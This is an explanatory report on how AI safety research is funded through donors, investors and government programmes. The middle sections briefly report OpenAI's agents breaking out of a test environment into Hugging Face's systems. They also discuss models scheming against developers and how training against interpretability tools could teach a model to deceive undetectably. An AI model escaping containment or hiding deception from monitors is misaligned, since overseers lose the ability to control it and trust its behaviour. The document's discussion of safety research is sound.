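# Funding AI safety research beyond philanthropy and venture capital: the models and their governance

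## Who pays for AI safety research, and why other sources are sought

AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can and will do), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and security (protecting it from theft and keeping it contained). Most of the money comes from a few very rich donors and from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments and investors contribute less. The best public estimate is that donors will give about three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025. Many of the people who depend on donors' money, and some of those who distribute it, still want funding to come from more sources.

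### What the research costs

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, gives a rule of thumb that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add roughly 30%, and offices, travel and computing account for the rest. The rule is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits with very different ratios of total spending to wages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent 1.6 times its wage bill, while Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control AI systems that may resist control, spent 3.3 times.

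A hypothetical group of ten people who test frontier models and publish their findings might cost $3 million a year. If total costs are twice salaries, the average salary is $150,000. With the same salaries, the group would cost $2.4 million at MIRI's ratio or almost $5 million at Redwood's. Those salaries would be low by industry standards. The same post's guesses, now old, put median salaries at $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic.

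Computing costs can raise a budget quickly. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, already had a fast-growing computing budget in late 2024, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a forum post by someone who had just helped a large fund choose its grants. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, described its staff encouraging grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

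Access to models is harder to price, because the most useful kind is not for sale. Anyone can pay to query a released model, but testing an unreleased one, or one with its safeguards switched off, requires the company's permission. OpenAI acknowledged something close to this in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to a British research fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports its statement that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, though independent research "remains essential". In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in a Redwood scientist and two METR researchers, who spent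 six days on its premises investigating.

### Why customers pay for so little of it

A customer will pay only for the part of the benefit it receives. Suppose the example group spends its whole $3 million on finding a flaw in a model that 1,000 firms use, and that the flaw would cost each firm $10,000. The finding is worth $10 million in total, well above its cost, but no single firm will pay more than $10,000 for it. Once the group publishes, every firm has the result whether it paid or not, so each does best by waiting for the others to pay. The group could keep the finding secret and sell it, but then most of the people at risk would never hear of it. With catastrophic risks, the gap between who benefits and who might pay is wider, since the people who benefit include billions who never bought an AI product.

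A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that a seller can't easily withhold from people who don't pay. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) applies this idea to public data on AI progress, which companies have "little commercial incentive" to produce. Coefficient pays a nonprofit, Epoch AI, to produce it. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, made a similar argument in an interview reported by TNW, saying that philanthropy can move faster than government and that nobody should want the companies to regulate themselves. Neither source measures how much markets underpay, so the case rests on the theory of public goods, which is old and fairly solid.

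Companies do, however, pay for safety research that improves their products. OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) counts as a safety contribution in the January 2025 overview, and it also made chatbots that people wanted to use. Theorem, which builds tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, started as a research nonprofit and became a startup. The funding gap is widest for work like the example group's, which involves publishing test results that the company that makes the model may not welcome.

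### From Musk's grants to the field of 2026

The first sizeable academic programme dates from 2015. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million, the first wave of a $10 million programme. Elon Musk supplied most of the $7 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

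Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The field was very small at first. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of about $9 million for 2017, citing AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the usual source for those years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became the second large donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. A third, the FTX Future Fund, launched and collapsed in 2022. By late 2024 more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, and groups eligible for its money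 often got 80% of their funding from it.

Totals for those years vary widely by source. For 2024, a table a reader posted under *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives Open Philanthropy $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving puts its own 2024 commitments at $168 million, counting technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people). A comparison with climate philanthropy in its 2025 appeal for more funders implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for the field in 2024. That total is hard to reconcile with either figure if Good Ventures really supplied more than half of it. The counts probably define "AI safety" differently.

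Funding for AI safety research is clearly growing. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026; it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. New funders include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The British government runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund with over £27 million for about 60 projects. Its backers include OpenAI and Microsoft (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

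The fullest list of grantmakers is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a small funder and includes itself in the list. The right-hand column below, condensed from the bulletin's notes, shows how uncertain many of the 2026 figures are.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its stated allocation |
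| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate; $130m+ in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring material it later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | "Up to" figure for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | Year-end plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations of its main 2026 round |
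| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate; most awards not yet public |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Ten months' giving, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10m | €50m spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months' giving, extrapolated |
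| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by the fund it replaced |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion. Both sums are rough, partly because some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot regrants it, though Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to matter much. Coefficient also counts commitments, and its recent grants run for several years, including more than $70 million to Redwood over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three, so part of the billion dollars counted for 2026 will pay for work in 2028.

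The companies' spending on their own safety teams is missing altogether. The only estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, $32 million a year for four companies combined, comes from multiplying guessed team sizes by guessed salaries and doubling the result. It assumes Anthropic has 164 employees, so it is not usable for 2026.

Funding is more concentrated than the fall in Coefficient's share from 72% to 54% suggests, because some of the funders in the table share donors. Manifund reports that Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also paid for $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026, with Tallinn paying for the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. A group with grants from all three could list three funders and still depend mostly on two people. However, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200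 million directed from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes, more than double the previous year's amount.

After Manifund's update, Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the company and its founders have pledged a good deal of that wealth to charity (KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). How much will reach safety research, and when, is still uncertain.

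### The case for other sources

The oldest worry is dependence on one donor. If the example group gets 80% of its budget from one foundation and the foundation leaves, the remaining $600,000 will pay for only two of its ten staff. If the foundation's share had been capped at 40%, the group could keep six. The donor's reasons for leaving may have nothing to do with the work. By late 2024 Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of organisation, and *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in* estimated that those groups then faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's round. Some groups can't take an American foundation's money on any terms. Think tanks outside the United States, for example, may not want to look like its instrument.

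Coefficient Giving largely agrees. In its 2025 appeal, it admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety work, and said it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. It also said that many of its best grantees want less than half of their money from any one source. It claimed that the grants it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The true figure may be lower, because Coefficient was rating its own advice in a post meant to recruit clients.

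Funders also have too few people to give the money away. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, enough to fund ten example groups, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by one of its staff. When Coefficient fails to fill the post, the money usually goes unspent for another year. Other funders are just as short of people. One of SFF's part-time recommenders warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that even with extra hours there was no way to investigate all the promising applications seriously.

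Staff shortages slow funding decisions, though not everywhere. SFF closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. The example group would have spent about $1.3 million between those dates. The head of the company that runs the round acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Schmidt Sciences had promised two sets of decisions for summer 2026 and had announced neither by November. By contrast, BlueDot answers requests for up to $20,000 in five days on average, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Quick decisions seem to go to very small requests and to people a funder is already courting, and a ten-person group asking for $3 million may fit neither description.

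The newest concern is donors' ties to the companies under study. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) says that many of those who pay for work on AI's risks also built or financed the industry. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving to Anthropic after almost seven years as a researcher at the foundation.

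None of this shows that a funder ever distorted a finding. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures now donate any equity they acquire in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity, so that they have no stake in how AI policy turns out. This covers only their own investments, not the donors' existing wealth, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies will fall too, perhaps just when scrutiny matters more. One of the people Chen consulted, however, wondered whether safety money would matter less if AI stalled. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a crash in AI shares is. The only figure in Chen's post, a 10% chance of a fall of around 80% within two years, came from an AI model, and the person who passed it on would have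 guessed higher.

### The reply from the grantmakers

Some grantmakers disagree. They think the money is useful because a small group of well-informed people chooses the grants. Coefficient's staff have seen what hundreds of AI grants have and haven't achieved since 2015, and grantees tell them things they would not publish.

In the comments under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who had sometimes served as a temporary recommender for SFF named five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. The commenter argued that SFF moves millions after a month or two of part-time work, so either choosing grants is easy and Coefficient should just do it, or it is hard and SFF is doing harm. Coefficient's grantmaker replied that a good group can have a funding gap for mundane reasons: it may be deliberately seeking other donors, its next project may be worthwhile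 but fall below Coefficient's bar, or Coefficient may have reviewed it too recently to look again or not yet reached it in the queue. In a few cases, the grantmaker knew something discouraging that SFF's recommenders perhaps did not. The grantmaker added that new hires would spend most of their time working out which organisations ought to exist and finding founders for them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

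It's a decent answer to the puzzle, but two of its four reasons support the critics' point. Both are essentially that Coefficient doesn't have the time, and a second funder with its own staff would help with that.

The other half of the reply is that money is no longer the main constraint. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is now staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that billionaires already fund most of the obvious things, and that small donors matter chiefly to partisan groups and political candidates, who can't take certain kinds of institutional money.

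The claim that "money is no longer scarce" comes mostly from people who fund large, well-connected organisations. It looks right for an established group that Coefficient likes, but wrong for smaller, less connected groups. When the platform grantmaking.ai gave out $1 million in July 2026, it received 581 applications and its reviewers endorsed 91, but it funded only 33. At least 58 projects that a reviewer thought worth backing got nothing from that round.

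### Five questions to ask of any money

If the total amount of funding is no longer the main problem, its terms matter more. A group that tests frontier models needs to know who can withdraw the funding, who chooses the research, who controls publication, who gains from a given finding, and how long the funding lasts. The answers will differ for a company contract, a government grant and a payment in cryptocurrency. In the simplest case, a plain grant, a foundation with a single donor might give the example group $6 million for two years on ordinary terms.

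1. Who can end the money? One donor. A signed agreement should protect the two years, but nothing obliges the donor to renew. Anything short of a signed agreement is weaker still: in October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements.

2. Who picks the work? The group does, on paper, since it wrote the proposal. But it wrote the proposal for a reader. Coefficient's own grantmaker speaks of "creative steering and reshaping by the investigator" as a frequent part of the process, and a group that hopes for renewal will do some of the steering unasked.

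3. Who controls publication? The group, provided the agreement doesn't say otherwise. If the tests need inside access to a model, the company that gives the access may add conditions of its own, and the donor can do little about them.

4. Who gains from a given finding? That depends on what the donor owns and believes. A donor with a fortune in AI shares gains a little from a reassuring result. A donor who gives out of fear of AI may warm to an alarming one, and so may the group, whose next grant depends on people continuing to worry.

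5. How long does the money last? Twenty-four months. If the donor decides at month 18 not to renew, the group has $1.5 million in hand and six months to replace its entire income. A round as slow as SFF's in 2026 would use up more than five of them.

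## Taking grants from donors or capital from investors

A donor gives money away and afterwards has only the power to decline to give more. An investor buys a stake in an organisation and hopes to sell it later for far more. Most other ways of funding safety research are variations on one of these two.

### From application to renewal

Several of the largest funders have no application process, so groups that want their money have to get noticed first. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research, according to Manifund. Other funders are easier to approach. The GTR AI Safety Fund, in Berlin, asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to respond within 21 days. In SFF's preliminary stage, about 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give as fast "speculation grants". Winning one guarantees that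 an application is eligible for the next main round.

If the proposal looks promising, the funder's staff review the budget, call people who know the applicants' work and ask about whatever seems weak. The two sides then sign an agreement that sets the sum, the payment dates and the restrictions.

Grant restrictions vary a lot. A general support grant can pay for anything within the organisation's mission, and Coefficient gave BlueDot one worth $25.6 million over three years. A project grant pays only for the work in the proposal. The Foresight Institute's latest call, for grants of typically $30,000 to $100,000, capped overhead at 10% and required grantees to open-source all funded work. If rent and administration take 20% of the example group's spending, it would have to find half of that money elsewhere. The open-source rule could be a bigger problem, because the group's tests may include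 working attacks on a model, which it would have to publish.

Once the money arrives, the group usually reports once or twice a year on what it did and what it spent. Those reports also begin its case for renewal, which a sensible group starts discussing well before the money runs out.

### How a funder steers without giving orders

Suppose the example group wants to run a test that its only donor considers a distraction. The group guesses that running it would cut the chance of renewing its $6 million grant from 80% to 70%. That 10-point drop would cost the group $600,000 in expected funding, on top of the staff time, even if the donor said nothing. If the donor supplied only 40% of the budget, the same drop would cost $240,000.

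Those probabilities are invented, and a real group has only hints. Some hints are public, such as Tallinn's published list of priorities, which includes speed limits and off-switches for AI. The company that runs SFF's rounds also says it does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. A group about to publish an alarming result has to guess whether a blunt title would count, and it will probably choose a milder one. Other hints are private, such as a grantmaker asking twice about the same budget line.

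Some of this steering is useful, since the donor may well be right that the test is a distraction. But the group can't easily tell good advice from mere preference, and it faces the same consequences for ignoring either.

### More funders, and the funders' own constraints

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, has tried to reduce its dependence on any one donor. It secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Its main supporters are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund, backed by an association of frontier AI companies. FAR.AI expects having several funders to help it stay independent and keep operating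 if funding conditions change.

That is plausible, but FAR.AI does not say how much each funder gives, and five equal shares would protect it far better than one share of 80% and four small ones. The protection also depends on the funders lasting. The AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down, and Manifund found no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, joined SFF's funders in 2026, so an SFF grant now adds less variety to a budget that already includes a Coefficient grant. FAR.AI also advises SFF, one of its own funders, as a member of a panel that gave non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants.

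Funders work under constraints that applicants rarely see. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a project of a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), made small grants from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written by one of the managers, gives three reasons. The first is that full-time grantmaking leaves too little time for the direct work that teaches people which neglected ideas are good. The second is that the managers wanted to do other things, including Lightcone Commons, which one of them had just started. The third is "institutional friction". Many of the grants this manager was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy and advocacy, and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. Over time, the manager wrote, "I found myself shaping what I was willing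 to consider" around what CEA could comfortably handle.

CEA had the same quiet influence one level up, without having to forbid anything. An applicant with an awkward project might have seen only a rejection or a long wait.

CEA does not deserve most of the blame for the closure, though. The manager called CEA's caution reasonable, and the fund had already shrunk. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but $1.2 million in 2025, while other grantmakers moved into its field. Its successor at CEA, the Transformative AI Fund, still accepts the awkward kinds of application and received about $0.9 million of the remaining $3.7 million. The rest was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it won't carry its evaluation of the old fund over to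 the new one.

### What an investor buys

Now suppose an investor pays the example group $10 million for 20% of its shares. (The group has to become a company first, since a charity has no shares to sell.) That price values the company at $50 million, including the new cash. The investor wants ten times the money back, so the 20% stake has to be worth $100 million and the company $500 million.

Investors look for a tenfold return because most start-ups fail. If an investor puts $10 million into each of ten companies, and seven return nothing, two return the original stake and one returns ten times the stake, the $100 million becomes $120 million, which is a poor return after a decade.

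The target also rises over time because each later round creates new shares, which shrinks existing shareholders' percentages. This is called dilution. If two more rounds each sell 20% of the company, the first investor's holding falls to 20% × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%, and the company has to be worth about $780 million. To collect, the investor then needs an exit, meaning a sale to a larger company or a stock-market listing. A company that stays small, breaks even and does good research for thirty years would delight a donor but be a failure for a venture fund, which usually has to repay its own backers in about ten years.

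Investors often want a seat on the board as well. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the budget and votes on any sale. Apax Digital took a seat when it led a $140 million round in August 2026 for Alice (2026), which tests and defends AI systems. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* says that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024 but lacked the power to help steer it, because Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board. This probably understates Microsoft's influence, since a company that will need more money listens to whoever might provide it.

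### Which safety work can sell at that scale

Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $800 million and has recurring revenue approaching $100 million a year, a ratio of about eight. The example group now spends $3 million a year and sells nothing. As a rough estimate using Alice's ratio, it would need about $62 million in annual revenue to be worth $500 million, and almost $100 million to reach the investor's target after adjusting for dilution.

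Security work can plausibly reach those figures, because any firm that uses AI might buy it. Alice has over 150 researchers, enough for fifteen example groups. But it also polices abuse on platforms such as TikTok, and its total revenue doesn't show how much comes from AI. Gray Swan (2026), a company from Carnegie Mellon University that attacks AI models to find their weak points, raised $40 million in May. It claims more than 20 customers and citations in 11 recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models.

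Monitoring has a similar market. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models scheme (covertly work against their developers), now sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Apollo previously operated under a charity that acted as its legal host, and became a public benefit corporation in January. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. Its first funding round, of undisclosed size, was oversubscribed, and the investors included Macroscopic, which also makes grants.

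Interpretability has attracted the highest prices. Goodfire was a public benefit corporation from its first $7 million round. It then raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information reported on a possible sale of Goodfire in November, in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. It also puts Anthropic's stake at $1 million. A sale at the reported price would have returned about four times the February investors' money in under a year.

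The example group's own work is much harder to sell. Perhaps ten companies train models that the group would want to test before release. If each paid $5 million a year, revenue would be $50 million, still short of the target, and every customer would be a company whose failures the group exists to publish. Forecasting risks, or checking whether a developer keeps its safety promises, has even fewer likely buyers.

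### Whether investment changes the research

Goodfire's shift is the best documented. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced its $150 million round, Goodfire said it was "beginning to invest more energy" in training models, as well as in understanding models that others had trained. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes this as a new pillar of Goodfire's research agenda, called Intentional Design. The announcement reports an early result in which training guided by interpretability tools halved a language model's hallucinations.

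Many safety researchers distrust this use of the tools. If a tool detects signs of deception inside a model and the developer trains the model to stop producing them, the model may learn to deceive in a form the tool can't detect. The developer would then have lost its means of checking. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum post, raises this objection but notes that Goodfire instead breaks each training update into parts by meaning and chooses which to apply. The post leaves open whether this difference is enough to avoid the problem, and it's hard to see how anyone could know without testing whether the tools still work after heavy training of this kind.

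None of this shows that investors asked for the change. The researchers may have wanted it anyway and raised the money to make it. Apollo's new product team is easier to connect to investment, since Apollo said it raised the round to build out its product work, but it also said it was expanding its research.

### What public benefit status adds

Ordinary company directors work mainly for shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a public benefit corporation must also advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. The legal duty is less strict than this suggests. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies incorporate, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get,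 and an informed decision by directors with no personal stake normally satisfies this duty.

Enforcement is even weaker. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. A member of the public harmed by a neglected mission has no claim under this duty. Most of those who can enforce the mission would therefore profit from neglecting it. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also drop the status. A donor who cared about the example group's mission could gain the right to sue by buying 2% of a $50 million company for $1 million, but would still need to win the case.

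This is why some companies add their own protections. Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He can object and make a dispute awkward, but the other two directors can outvote him. Luthien, another safety organisation turning from a nonprofit into a company, has a similar seat in its charter but has deferred filling it and set no deadline. Its founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes, so they keep control as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission only if the founders stay committed to it.

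### The case for safety start-ups, and the objections

Apollo's main argument is that demand for its tests was growing fast and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Shares also help with hiring. Half a percent of a company worth $500 million is $2.5 million, and a nonprofit has nothing like that to give a researcher with an offer from OpenAI. Customers also give feedback faster than donors. If a monitor misses a dangerous command or keeps raising false alarms, its users will complain within days.

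That feedback covers only failures that customers can see, so it won't reveal that a monitor misses a kind of deception no one has yet detected. The need to sell therefore pushes a company towards today's problems over the ones that may matter most. Apollo tries to counter this by working on problems it expects to carry over to more capable systems, keeping the product team separate from the researchers, and continuing to use philanthropic money for its governance work and some of its research. This plan is reasonable, but it will be harder to follow when the product needs staff and the research can't pay for itself.

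Another worry is that a start-up hoping to sell itself has a reason to keep its best methods secret. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations examine its internal models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will also publish some. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

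However, nonprofits accepted limits in the same programme. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, can't share results about internal-only models with the public. Apollo, a company, will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo can interview. OpenAI can impose that restriction because Apollo needs its permission, which Apollo would also have needed if donors had funded it.

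The objection about capabilities is harder to answer. A method that halves hallucinations also makes a model more useful, and more useful models bring in money for building stronger ones. Defenders of safety start-ups reply that far more people already work on capabilities, so a few small companies hardly change the pace. That reply works for headcount but is weaker for a single technique that every frontier AI company could copy. Goodfire, for example, hopes its methods will change how people train models.

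### The five questions for grants and shares

The table compares two ways to fund the example group: grants from several donors, the largest covering 40% of the budget, and $10 million from one investor for 20% of the shares.

| Question | Several grants | Venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the money? | Each donor, when its own grant runs out | Nobody can normally recall it, but the company may close if investors refuse the next round |
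| Who picks the work? | The group, with renewal in mind | Founders and the board, with customers and the next round in mind |
| Who controls publication? | The group, within each grant's terms | The company, which may profit from keeping results private |
| Who gains from a given finding? | Depends on the donors' holdings and beliefs | Shareholders, including staff, if it helps sell the product |
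| How long does the money last? | Usually one to three years | 40 months at present spending |

The 40-month estimate is optimistic because the investor is paying for growth. If the group doubles to 20 people, the money lasts 20 months. Raising another round might take six months, so the company would have about 14 months to find customers for something it has never sold.

An organization can move from taking grants to selling shares much more easily than it can move back. Apollo had told its donors since 2023 that it might become a company, and it paid its old nonprofit for the work those donors had funded. A company that wants to become a charity again has to persuade its shareholders to give up their shares.

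## Applying for government money

Governments can fund research that customers won't pay for, and they don't need to sell a stake in it later. In return, a group that takes public money accepts audits and national priorities, which an election can change.

### Four ways a government pays

Public bodies award most of their money for university research through competitive grants. They announce topics, reviewers score the proposals, and the winners do roughly what they proposed. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, instead gives a programme manager a goal, a budget and wide freedom to choose people and drop projects. Britain set up its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a similar design.

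A government can also buy specific work under a contract. It might pay the example group $500,000 to test whether one model can help with cyberattacks and to deliver a report within six months. The group would know what it had to deliver, but the government would usually decide who could read the report.

Finally, governments employ researchers themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), advertises over 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models" on its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*. It recruits from the same small pool of people as the groups it funds.

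### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a competitive grant fund, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026, new backers had brought the total to £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about one application in 13 succeeded. If the full £27 million went to those projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, though some of that may be computing credits.

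The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* left one week between the deadline and the shortlist. Some applications had arrived earlier, but staff can't have spent long on each. They judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and team. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with the help of a "research sponsor", a researcher at the institute. Sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel, so no panel member judged a proposal they had helped to write.

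Much of the work is theoretical. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose end point should follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Economists from Yale and MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember or forget about its users. It is too early to judge most of this work. So far, the fund's main result has been to attract mathematicians and economists to a field that had few of them.

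Universities, nonprofits and companies from any country could apply. Winners own what they invent. Under DSIT's published standard agreement, the government gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results to support other projects, and it may pass that licence on. The agreement covers only projects that DSIT funds, and other funders may set different terms.

### Safeguarded AI and AI Forge

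David Dalrymple designed ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around his idea of a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid, and a list of outcomes to avoid. The AI system would have to supply a proof that its proposed action kept the risk of those outcomes below a set limit. The gatekeeper would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed. Nobody has yet made this work for a general-purpose AI model, partly because a proof about a power grid is only as reliable as the mathematical model of the grid.

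An ARIA programme director takes advice from reviewers but doesn't have to follow a panel's ranking. The director can therefore make large bets, and the original plan reserved £18 million for a single organisation to do the machine-learning research. But good work outside the director's plan has little chance of funding. The example group tests existing models and doesn't produce mathematical proofs about them, so it would probably fall outside the plan. ARIA accepts companies, universities and nonprofits, but normally expects more than half of a project's work to take place in Britain. It has favoured open licences for the programme's basic mathematical tools, which suits a group that wants to publish.

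AI Forge is newer and gives companies a larger role. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and government bodies will "identify, fund, and manage" university-led projects, with a nonprofit as administrator. The topics are interpretability, resistance to deliberate attacks, and control (keeping an AI system within limits even if it tries to get round them).

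Projects should cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade. Members of the forum would share the intellectual property, preferably through open-source licences. Researchers should be able to publish fairly freely if DARPA treats the projects as fundamental research, which American policy has generally left unrestricted since 1985. For more sensitive work, DARPA can insist on reviewing papers before publication.

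AI Forge had made no awards by October 2026. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses to a request for information, and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". This seems to overstate the evidence, because the request asked universities to describe their expertise and facilities, and a university had little to lose by answering a potential funder.

### What the example group could get

The example group is an American nonprofit. The table uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, as implied by OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

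| Award | Could the group receive it? | Amount | Share of one year's $3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, usual maximum | Yes | £1m ($1.34m) | 45% |
| Alignment Project, average | Yes | £450,000 ($600,000) | 20% |
| AI Forge, low end | Only through a university, if the rules allow partners | $750,000 | 25%, before the university's share |
| AI Forge, $3m project | As above | $3m | 100%, before the university's share |

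The Alignment Project is the only realistic choice, but the group would have to adapt its work because the fund supports ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, and a test only measures them. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows projects on new threats if the work is useful for safety, so a new method for detecting deception might qualify.

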